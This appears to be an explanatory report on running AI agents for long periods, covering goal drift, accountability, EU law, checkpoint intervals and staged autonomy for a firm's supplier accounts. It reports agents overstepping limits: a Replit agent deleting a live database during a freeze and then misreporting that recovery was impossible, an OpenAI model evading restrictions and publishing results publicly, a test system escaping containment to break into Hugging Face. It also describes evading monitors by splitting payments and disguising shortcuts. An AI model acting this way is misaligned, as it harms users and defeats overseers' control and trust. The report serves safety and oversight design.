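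Anthropic gave much of the credit to the procedures. The chief executive helped less, because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. This fits the earlier finding that a verifier adds little if it has the same information and weaknesses as the worker. But the models, tools and procedures changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

Customers could still talk Claudius into bad ideas. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When staff reported shoplifting, it offered one of them a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Rare requests like these are unlikely to appear in a developer's test set, but a shop that stays open long enough will get some.

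### Other businesses in public

The same arrangement did badly when outsiders tested it. Futurism reports on a kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where one agent ran the shop and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A long deployment differs from a long task in more than the number of steps, because customers who are refused by the agent can come back with a better story, and they succeed if it gives in even once.

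By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines, more than 500 users and six models in service, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Total sales exceeded $14,000. This is turnover, not profit, so it is evidence that agents can keep a small shop trading but not that they can run it well.

A larger trial is under way in San Francisco, where Andon Labs took out a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month. Observer reports that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Without sales, the money would run out in about 13 months on rent alone. Luna has to honour commitments to a landlord and staff that will outlast any context window it works in. The founders say they monitor every interaction, so success would not show that an agent could run a shop unsupervised.

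Agents that have to invent a business as well as run it have fared worse so far. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start their own companies with real money. Eight of the companies on its site, including a funeral programme service and a translation service, have together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. But new businesses often lose money, and poor business ideas would explain these results at least as well as a failure to stay reliable over time.

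### Whether agents drift from their goals

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually pursues its assigned goal less strongly. Chen and colleagues treat it as a loss of coherence. They define coherence as keeping one's actions consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. In one of Sonnet's poor runs on Vending-Bench, the agent had failed to stock its vending machine but blamed the low sales on the location. It then spent its time on permits and a tax number for a new site. It was still trying to run a profitable business, but its work no longer had much to do with the machine it managed.

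An experiment can distinguish drift from a simple misunderstanding, which a deployment like that can't do. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulation of share trading, then had the environment push them towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context as it became longer.

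*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and found them largely robust, even under deliberate pressure to change goals. But many of the same models drifted from their goals when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently. The length of the history alone seems to do less harm to newer models than its contents. Sinha and colleagues found the same when they put wrong sums into the context. The firm may be most at risk when a new model takes over supplier accounts along with a history of months in which another model drifted.

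Even the newer results come from simulated trading, where the goal is explicit and every action bears on it. An agent that has kept to its main goal throughout could still fail to apply a rule it has not used for six weeks.

### Instructions broken in extended use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was in his second week of building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

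The agent could have deleted the live database on the first day. Time mattered because, by the second week, the database held valuable data and the agent had been told to observe a freeze. The agent may also have become less likely to follow that instruction after days of conversation, but the public accounts don't show whether it did. Replit's remedy works either way because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering anything.

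Length played a clearer part in a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. By her account, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compressed the context, and her instruction was lost in the summary. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The test didn't reveal this problem because the small inbox never produced enough text to trigger the compression. No outsider has reconstructed the run, so this explanation rests on her account alone.

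### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It gave a limited group of its staff access to the model, saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured, and paused that access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

The tests had missed two things. The first was that this model often kept trying to get round restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one evaluation, its instructions said to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public site because the public project's instructions asked for publication. The second was a gap in controls that judge one action at a time, since each action can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole series. In the supplier accounts, an agent that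 needs approval for payments above £5,000 could pay a £12,000 bill in three parts of £4,000.

OpenAI then made several changes before restoring limited access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen, because a test should match the length and kind of work the model will really do.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models did this worse on long runs.
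- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, and it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed. The comparison is approximate because the replay covered only a small set of cases and the model did not always attempt the same action again.

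The length of the runs seems to have contributed in two ways. A persistent model can try many times to get around a restriction during a long run, which exposes a tendency it had from the start. But if models also remember their instructions less well on long runs, length is itself a cause. OpenAI reports that training aimed at this problem kept the model following its instructions for longer. This supports the second explanation, though OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly the model had been losing track of its instructions or how much the training helped.

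## Answering for a task and answering for a period of service

OpenAI could pause its own model and study what had gone wrong. The firm with the supplier accounts also has to explain the missed payment to the supplier and, at the end of the year, to its auditor. How well anyone can explain it depends partly on how long the agent had been working.

### What accountability requires

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to. The forum can ask for information about what the actor did, discuss it with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun draws on work in political science, including Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In Bovens's definition, the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face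 consequences.

Consequences must be possible, but they can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose any. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability. If the firm published its agent's logs on a website, nobody in particular would have to read them, and nobody could demand an explanation. He traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and notes that by the early twelfth century English kings ruled through central audits and accounts due twice a year.

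Kun argues that the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct rather than to punish past conduct. His model therefore includes a stage after the sanction, in which developers update the AI.

### Accountable systems and accountable owners

An AI agent can give an explanation when asked, though it may be wrong, but the agent can't face consequences the way an employee can. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of a scientist who loosens a numerical check so that a failed simulation appears to succeed, knowing this could end their career. If an AI agent does the same, engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but it had nothing at stake when it acted, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

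The blogger dr0l3 (2026), in *The limits of AI*, writes that there is nobody to sue, because every copy of a model is identical and its developer can replace it at any time. Willison (2026), in *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, concludes that an agent should never be the "directly responsible individual" for a project. The term, which apparently began at Apple, means the person who ultimately answers for the project's success or failure.

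If a future system cared about its own survival or reputation, penalties could influence it. DeBardeleben accepts that such a system is possible but doubts that developers should aim to build one, since it might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

For now, a person or an organisation has to be accountable for the agent, though not necessarily the firm alone. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, while the customer would answer for fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a warning. Providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond.

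### Four conditions for holding someone to a result

Naming a responsible party achieves little unless the forum can reach a judgement and act on it. This requires an agreed standard, a record of what happened, a traceable cause, and a timely remedy.

| Condition | One invoice | Three months of supplier accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | The entry matches the invoice | Clear for some duties, such as never paying twice, but vague for others, such as how much to concede in a dispute |
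| Record | The invoice and the ledger entry | About 11,000 steps, with notes, summaries, emails and approvals by clerks |
| Traceable cause | One of about 12 steps | Perhaps a step from weeks earlier, by an older model or a person |
| Remedy in time | Correct the entry before the payment goes out | Ask a stranger to return the money |

The standard probably suffers least. The firm can write down many of its rules on the first day and settle others as cases arise. Kun cites research on bureaucracies suggesting that discussion helps the person in charge work out what they want. If a manager regularly goes through disputed bills, the standard could be clearer in the third month than in the first. Without those discussions, the firm may judge the agent by rules that nobody had stated when it acted.

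The record weakens mainly because of what it leaves out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule that a program can check depends on information the log never captures, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. If the firm's log stores every change of bank details and every payment but no telephone calls, the firm can't tell from it whether the agent rang any supplier before accepting new details. A clerk could ring the supplier and ask after one invoice, but after three months the supplier may not remember.

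Logs can also omit failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the check or evaded it.

A record also has to be safe from later alteration. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such records. Deciding what to record is harder, because it requires predicting which facts will matter in a dispute three months later.

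Tracing the cause of a failure becomes much harder over time. Leading models usually could not find the first mistake in Rahman and colleagues' coding and computer-use runs, even though these were far shorter than three months. Organisations have long had a similar difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A decision passes through several people, and some leave before anyone sees that it was bad. He describes the result as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An agent's saved notes can cause the same problem if one model writes a rule in week two and its replacement follows it in week ten.

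More than one party may also have contributed to a failure. In the supplier accounts, the agent chose a supplier by name alone, but a clerk may have created two nearly identical supplier records, and an engineer may have let the payment software accept an order that was already fully billed. If the agent passes work to other agents, even more parties are involved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain of delegation or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. Since an agent has no money of its own, its provider would presumably have to accept the liability.

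A good record can make the cause much easier to find, as a case from July 2026 shows. During an internal security evaluation at OpenAI, an AI system escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody had directed each step, but he traces the episode to human choices. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. The reconstruction helped explain the break-in but came too late to prevent it.

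How quickly a remedy has to come depends on the harm. Kun describes an algorithm whose ratings the Houston school district used to decide on teachers' dismissals and pay rises, although neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it reached them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses "accountability lag" to mean the widening gap between how fast AI extends what people can do and how fast institutions can govern it. In the supplier accounts, a much shorter delay can be too long, because payments go out every week.

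### People also fail over long periods

Firms leave bookkeepers in charge of accounts for years even though bookkeepers make mistakes. People also failed many of METR's longer tasks. A firm that would keep a person who failed occasionally over three months would be unfair to reject an agent with the same record. DeBardeleben grants that many AI systems will outperform many people at many tasks. He also points out that trust in a person usually depends on more than that person. Passengers trust a pilot partly because pilots are trained and crashes are investigated.

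The comparison therefore has to include the basis for trust. A bookkeeper will be much the same person next month, whereas an agent's track record loses some of its value whenever the provider changes the model, as the poor results of Claude Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench illustrate. But thousands of firms can use the same model, so a month of use could produce more experience than a bookkeeper's whole career. This would help only if the firms shared reports of failures, and a weakness in the model could affect all of them at once.

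A bookkeeper who has confused two suppliers with similar names will usually be careful with them afterwards. An AI agent ordinarily keeps a correction only if someone puts it in the agent's notes, its instructions or the surrounding software, as Claudius's return to discounts suggests. But a correction in the payment software applies to every later payment, and the firm keeps it when an employee leaves.

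Audit could work at least as well for an agent as for a person. The firm can record an agent's actions more fully than a bookkeeper's, and it can give the agent the same invoice again under controlled conditions. It can also keep the agent from approving its own payments, a precaution accountants ordinarily take with people. DeBardeleben similarly proposes that whatever process suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

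Liability is the hardest support to reproduce. A bookkeeper knows that hiding a loss risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution. An AI agent lacks this deterrent, which matters less for honest slips, such as picking the wrong one of two similar names, than when a shortcut would make the work look finished. An agent told to make the ledger agree with a supplier's statement could post an unexplained adjustment for the difference. A bookkeeper could do the same, but would have a personal reason not to. Training may make an agent less likely to take the shortcut, and a separate check may catch it, but the firm has to arrange both instead of relying on the agent's fear of being found out.

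The objection is right that occasional failure doesn't disqualify an agent from long-running work. But that doesn't mean the firm can treat the agent like a new employee, because an employee starts the job with much of what makes them trustworthy already in place, and for an agent someone has to build it.

### If only the firm can answer

An opposite objection is that only people and organisations can be accountable, so it makes no difference how long the agent works. We don't hold autopilots or medical devices to account, and the firm is liable for a wrong payment whether the agent made it on the first day or the ninetieth. Bovens's account lends this some support, because a court or regulator can hold an organisation responsible for the overall outcome without working out which individual did what. The unpaid supplier can claim its £1,840 without knowing which step went wrong.

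This settles who pays, but accountability also requires an explanation, and on Kun's view it should lead to better conduct. If the firm doesn't know what happened, it can neither explain it nor improve. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that to answer for a decision, someone must have understood the situation, weighed the trade-offs and been able to choose differently. dr0l3 similarly argues that the person in charge can skip the details but has to understand enough to notice when something is going wrong, and that one person can oversee only so much.

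At a minute each, a clerk could check all 900 ledger entries in the supplier accounts against their invoices in 15 hours. Reading all 11,000 of the agent's steps at the same pace would take about 183 hours, while a skilled clerk could do the whole job in about 100. The firm would therefore save no time by delegating the work if it had to read everything the agent did.

Checking each entry against its document is practical, but it misses failures that involve more than one entry. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the agent enters both copies, each entry matches its document. The clerk would find the duplicate only by comparing the two. The entries also would not show that the agent had skipped a telephone call or promised a supplier early payment. As the work goes on, the clerk has more entries and actions to check against one another, and more of the agent's decisions have taken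 effect by the time anyone finds a fault.

DeBardeleben thinks the objection is partly right, and his own argument relies on holding organisations responsible. He replies that liability has to shape the deployment before the agent acts, through preventive controls and evidence that people can review later. Otherwise the firm learns what it is liable for only after the damage is done. The need for these measures depends on what the agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. An agent that only summarises supplier emails for a clerk could run for months with few controls, while one that sends payments needs controls from the first day.

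### How EU law treats duration

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the measures of accuracy they used, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 15*. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

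This makes sustained performance a legal duty, but it doesn't limit how many failures are allowed over a period. A system that got one invoice in a hundred wrong, year after year, would be consistent. Average accuracy could also stay level from year to year while the agent got worse during each long run and recovered at the start of the next. The reference to intended purpose may help, because if a provider sells a system for running accounts over several months, a regulator could reasonably expect evidence from work of that length, not just from single invoices.

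Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale, throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the systems. This data could supply part of the record needed for accountability, but it will miss any failure that leaves no trace in it, such as an overpayment that the supplier does not report.

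The requirements in Article 15 do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, including Article 15, as White & Case explain in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed chapter, but the requirements it tells providers to monitor are mostly in Chapter III, so it can have little practical effect until they apply.

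The firm's agent would probably fall outside these rules in any case. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas in Annex III, and ordinary bookkeeping is not listed. If the firm wants its provider to answer for three months of work, it will have to write that into the contract, along with a limit on wrong payments per quarter and a right to see the agent's records.

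## Deciding how long to let a system run

A contract can settle who pays for a wrong payment, but the firm still has to decide how long its agent works between checks. Legal duties aside, the decision depends on four quantities:

- the failure rate at the intended length of run
- the cost of a failure
- the chance of catching a mistake in time
- the cost of checking

An extra check is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of invoices, and each mistake that isn't corrected before payment costs the firm £400 on average. In a week with 70 invoices, the expected loss is £280. A weekly check that catches 90 per cent of mistakes before payment would save about £250, so a clerk could spend several hours on it and the firm would still gain.

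Averages are a poor guide when one failure could ruin the firm. A single £60,000 payment to a fraudster would outweigh years of savings, so the firm should limit that loss directly, for example by having its bank block payments above a daily total. The limit works even if the firm's estimate of the failure rate is badly wrong.

The failure rate has to be measured on runs of the intended length, not inferred from a time horizon. A researcher at METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. The average failure may therefore take more work to fix as runs get longer.

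### The best interval between checks

Suppose an agent has a constant chance h of making a mistake at each step. A check that never errs runs after every m steps and takes as much effort as c steps. If the check finds a mistake, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats all m steps.

1. A segment is free of mistakes with probability e^(−hm), which is very nearly (1 − h)^m.
2. The agent therefore needs e^(hm) attempts per segment on average.
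3. Each attempt costs m + c steps, including the check.
4. Dividing by the m steps of useful work gives the relative cost, (m + c) × e^(hm) / m.

Shorter segments require more time for checking, while longer ones mean more work must be redone after a failure. If m is the length of a segment, c is the time each check takes, and h is the failure rate, the expected total time is lowest when m² + cm = c/h. Solving for m gives (√(c² + 4c/h) − c)/2, which is close to √(c/h) when h is small.

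If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step (h = 0.01) and a check takes as much work as four steps (c = 4), the best interval between checks is about 18 steps. A 200-step task then takes about 1.5 times the work of the steps alone, including checks and repeated steps. With one check at the end, only about one attempt in seven would succeed, and the task would take about 7.5 times the work. Any interval from 10 to 40 steps adds at most 12 per cent to the work required at the best interval, so the exact choice matters little. The best interval is roughly proportional to the square root of c/h, so an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes should go only about twice as long between checks.

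The rule comes from large computers, which save their state regularly in case of a fault. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, credit the first version to J. W. Young, who in 1974 put the best amount of work between saves at about √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between failures. With the figures above, Young's formula gives 28 steps, while √(c/h) gives 20. Young's interval is longer because a crash is obvious at once and destroys half a segment of work on average, while a silent mistake is found only at the check, after the agent has finished the whole segment.

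*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law for agents and tests it on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers predicted in advance the best interval between checks when each check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps. Of the intervals they tried, those needing the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. In a further trial on new chains, checking every four steps left one failure in 100 and took the equivalent of 25.2 steps per chain, which also matched the forecast.

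The test suited the formula because the chains were short and had no outside effects, and a program could do part of the checking for free. Even so, error rates varied sharply between points in a chain, contrary to the assumption that h is constant.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chance of a mistake varies between a low and a high value, the expected amount of work stays between the amounts for those two values. For example, if the chance of a mistake at each step stays between 0.005 and 0.02, checking every 18 steps takes between 1.3 and 1.8 times the work of the steps alone.

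The formula also treats the time a check takes as fixed, however long the segment is. This is true of a test suite that takes ten minutes to run whatever has changed, but not of a clerk who spends a minute on every entry, because waiting saves the clerk no time and leaves more work to redo after an error. If checking time is strictly proportional to segment length, it is best to check after every step.

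Going back to the last checkpoint works only if that checkpoint is free of mistakes, so the firm should check for them just before each save. If mistakes surface late, it also needs older copies. Aupy and colleagues considered a computer that suffers an error about every nine hours and keeps its last three saved states. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every clean copy during ten days of work is about 1 in 2,600. If a save takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes, and the risk rises to one in two, because three copies now cover less than two hours. The firm could have the same problem if it kept seven nightly copies of its agent's notes, because a mistake that comes to light only in a supplier's monthly statement would be in all seven.

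The cost formula's most important assumption is that retries fail independently. If the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, it may misread it on every attempt. The formula then no longer holds, because the agent could repeat the segment forever. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 failed runs, a restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again.

A limit on retries solves part of this problem. With h at 0.01, an ordinary 20-step segment fails 18 per cent of the time. Suppose one segment in 20 contains something the agent always gets wrong. After two consecutive failures, the chance that the segment is one of these is 62 per cent, and after four it is 98 per cent. A person should look at the segment by then, since further attempts would almost certainly fail.

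*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a more selective way to retry, in which a language model chooses which earlier state to restore. The model is told how often the agent has returned to each state without success, and is instructed to avoid any state that still contains the obstacle. Reviews at set times can also reveal that the agent has stopped making progress without recognising it.

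### Checks that miss mistakes

If each check misses 10 per cent of bad segments, some finished jobs contain mistakes. The table is for the same 200-step task, with h at 0.01 and each check taking as much work as four steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost relative to bare work, if checks are perfect | Finished jobs without a mistake, if checks miss 10% of bad segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 82% |
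| 10 | 1.5 | 81% |
| 18 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 40 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 200 | 7.5 | 61% |

At the cheapest interval, one finished job in five contains a mistake. Checking after every step more than triples the cost but removes hardly any of these mistakes. The agent makes an average of two mistakes per 200 steps of work, and a check that misses a tenth of them lets through an average of 0.2, however often the firm checks. Without a better check, therefore, at most about 82 per cent of finished jobs will be free of mistakes.

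A second check raises the maximum share of finished jobs that are clean if it misses different mistakes from the first. If it independently catches nine in ten bad segments, about 98 per cent of finished jobs are clean. Zhao and colleagues show that each extra independent check multiplies the odds of an accepted mistake by a/(1 − b), where a is the chance that it passes bad work and b the chance that it rejects good work. Two copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. The leading models that judged coding runs also missed far more than one failure in ten.

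### What a checkpoint cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's files and notes to an earlier state, but it doesn't recover money paid to a stranger or unsend emails that suppliers have read. A deleted record is still missing unless someone kept a copy. Restoring can even add to the damage. Wang and colleagues point out that in current frameworks, a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

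Ordinary payment software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request and ignoring any later request with the same identifier. This can fail with an agent because the model writes the request from scratch each time. If the software derives the identifier from the request, a slightly different request gets a different identifier. The firm could instead derive the identifier from the invoice and order numbers. It should leave out the supplier's name, because the agent in the original example made its two payments under different suppliers.

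Engineers handle crashes with durable execution. The software running the agent records the result of every step that affects the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts, skips the recorded steps and rebuilds its state from their results. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places an order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the server restarts in the second week, the agent retrieves the order from the record and goes on waiting, without ordering again. Each order still needs an identifier so that the supplier can recognize a repeat, because the server could crash after the supplier accepts the order but before the software records it.

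Durable execution ensures that the work continues, not that it is correct. If the agent ordered the wrong part, the record preserves the wrong order through every restart. Prakash lists other problems that durability does not solve, such as outcomes the agent never sees and changes in the world while it waits. For example, a manager's approval from Monday stays in the record even if the supplier raises the price on Wednesday.

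### Matching permissions to what the firm can undo

Since no checkpoint covers these outside effects, the agent's permissions should depend on how easily the firm can reverse each action.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or search the ledger | There is nothing to undo | No approval |
| Enter an invoice | Yes, until the payment goes out | No approval, with a check before payment |
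| Ask a supplier a question | No, but a second email usually puts it right | No approval, provided it promises nothing |
| Pay a known account | Only if the recipient cooperates | A program checks the account and the order first |
| Change bank details or delete records | Often too late once someone notices | A person confirms each one |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control. For most other actions, a separate model decides whether the user has authorised them. In one incident that informed this design, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it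 could have been someone else's. The firm's agent made much the same mistake when it chose a supplier by name.

Engineers can also make an action easier to reverse. If the accounts software moves deleted records to an archive for 90 days, staff can restore a record deleted by mistake during that time. If payments wait in a queue until Thursday, the firm can correct anything the agent entered since the previous Thursday. Spending limits should apply to totals as well as single payments, so that the agent can't get around them by splitting a large bill into several small ones.

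### The cost of human review

Caution also has drawbacks, the most obvious being the time it takes reviewers. If reviewing a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it, and the agent succeeds on only one attempt in five, reviewers spend as long checking its attempts as they would have spent doing the job themselves, even if computing becomes cheaper.

Well-placed checks can save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants checked either only at the end or also at intermediate points, chosen using a model to minimise total time. Each intermediate check was quicker because it covered fewer steps. Adding these checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

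Intermediate checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the agent made a mistake early and 2 per cent when it made one midway, but added 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. Every task in the comparison contained a planted mistake. With an agent that rarely errs, people would spend time on checks in every task but benefit in only a few.

Reviewers also lose concentration. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of requests for permission and that, over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, since careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless. But if attention does fade, a reviewer can catch more mistakes by checking fewer items. Suppose a clerk who reads all 900 invoice entries catches half of the nine mistakes, or 4.5 on average. If a program picks out 90 suspicious entries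 that contain six of the mistakes, and the clerk catches 90 per cent of those, the average rises to 5.4, though the clerk reads only a tenth of the entries.

Waiting for approval can also cost the firm money. If the packaging supplier offers a 2 per cent discount for prompt payment, the firm loses about £37 on a £1,840 invoice if approval comes too late. It also loses work that is worth doing only when an agent can do it cheaply, such as querying every small overcharge.

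### How much autonomy users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how users limit and supervise agents. The company had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude often overestimated human involvement, Anthropic found, so the true figures may be lower. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible.

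Even at that rate, an agent would take about 88 irreversible actions in 11,000 steps. The share would be much higher for the supplier accounts. If the agent paid each of the 900 invoices separately, payments alone would make up about 8 per cent of its steps. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where people can usually test and review work before releasing it.

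In data on Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

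Most of these stretches were short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, though that threshold had risen from less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It compares the turn lengths with METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but says the two measures are not directly comparable. It also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This evidence is more relevant, but Claude judged the successes and Anthropic sells the product. Neither comparison shows how often a much longer run would end in a serious mistake.

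### Extending the run in stages

The firm can gather that evidence itself by starting with short runs and lengthening them. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimated success rate after each success or failure in actual use. Suppose the firm counts the benchmark results as 20 invoices, 18 of them processed correctly. After 79 successes and one failure on its own invoices, the estimate rises from 90 to 97 per cent. If a check costs as much as processing four invoices, the best interval between checks grows from about 5 invoices to about 10.

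Longer runs should come with wider permissions only when the evidence covers both. The firm could proceed like this:

1. The agent drafts entries and a clerk posts them. After 300 varied invoices without a mistake, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent.
2. The agent posts entries itself, and a clerk approves the weekly payments.
3. The agent pays known suppliers up to a fixed weekly total, and a clerk checks the riskiest payments and the monthly statements.

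Evidence about whole runs accumulates slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one week-long run in 20 fails, the firm would need about 60 weeks without a failure. For three-month runs, it would need 60 quarters, or 15 years. It could speed this up by having copies of the agent work through past invoices, although this wouldn't test how suppliers respond to the agent. It could also restart the agent every Monday from a checked ledger. Three months would then be 13 week-long runs, and the firm's experience of week-long runs would be relevant to each.

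The firm should also decide in advance which events will shorten the run again. A payment to the wrong company could send the agent back a stage, and repeated attempts at a forbidden action could end the run at once. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the software stops the agent and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

The agent should be retested when its model changes, since a newer version can be less reliable. The firm could keep a set of past invoices, including every one the agent handled wrongly and every attempted fraud, and test the agent on them after each change to the model, its instructions or the harness. Even if the agent passes, it should start with shorter runs, because a fixed set of cases can't reveal new kinds of failure.

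### Two decisions

For the supplier accounts, suppose that the agent makes nine mistakes in 900 invoices, each costing £400 unless someone catches it before payment. A program that compares account and order numbers catches 90 per cent of the mistakes and costs almost nothing to run. A clerk, who costs £20 an hour, would catch 80 per cent of any mistakes left in the entries they read. The 90 riskiest payments, such as those to new accounts, account for 60 per cent of the remaining loss.

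| Checks over three months | Cost of checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £3,600 | £3,600 |
| The program | almost £0 | £360 | £360 |
| The program, and a clerk reads all 900 entries | £300 | £72 | £372 |
| The program, and a clerk reads the 90 riskiest payments | £30 | £187 | £217 |

With no checks, the agent costs more than the £2,000 the firm would pay a clerk to do the whole job in 100 hours, although a clerk would make some mistakes too. Of the checks, the program makes the largest difference. Having a clerk also read every payment costs slightly more than it saves, but having one read only the riskiest payments is clearly worthwhile.

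The square-root formula is less useful here, because correcting one entry rarely means redoing the others. The interval depends instead on the weekly payments. The agent can enter invoices unsupervised all week, as long as the program and the clerk finish their checks before the payments go out. Changes to bank details can't wait for the weekly check, so a person should confirm each one as it comes in. The agent can draft replies in disputes over damaged goods, but a person should decide what to concede.

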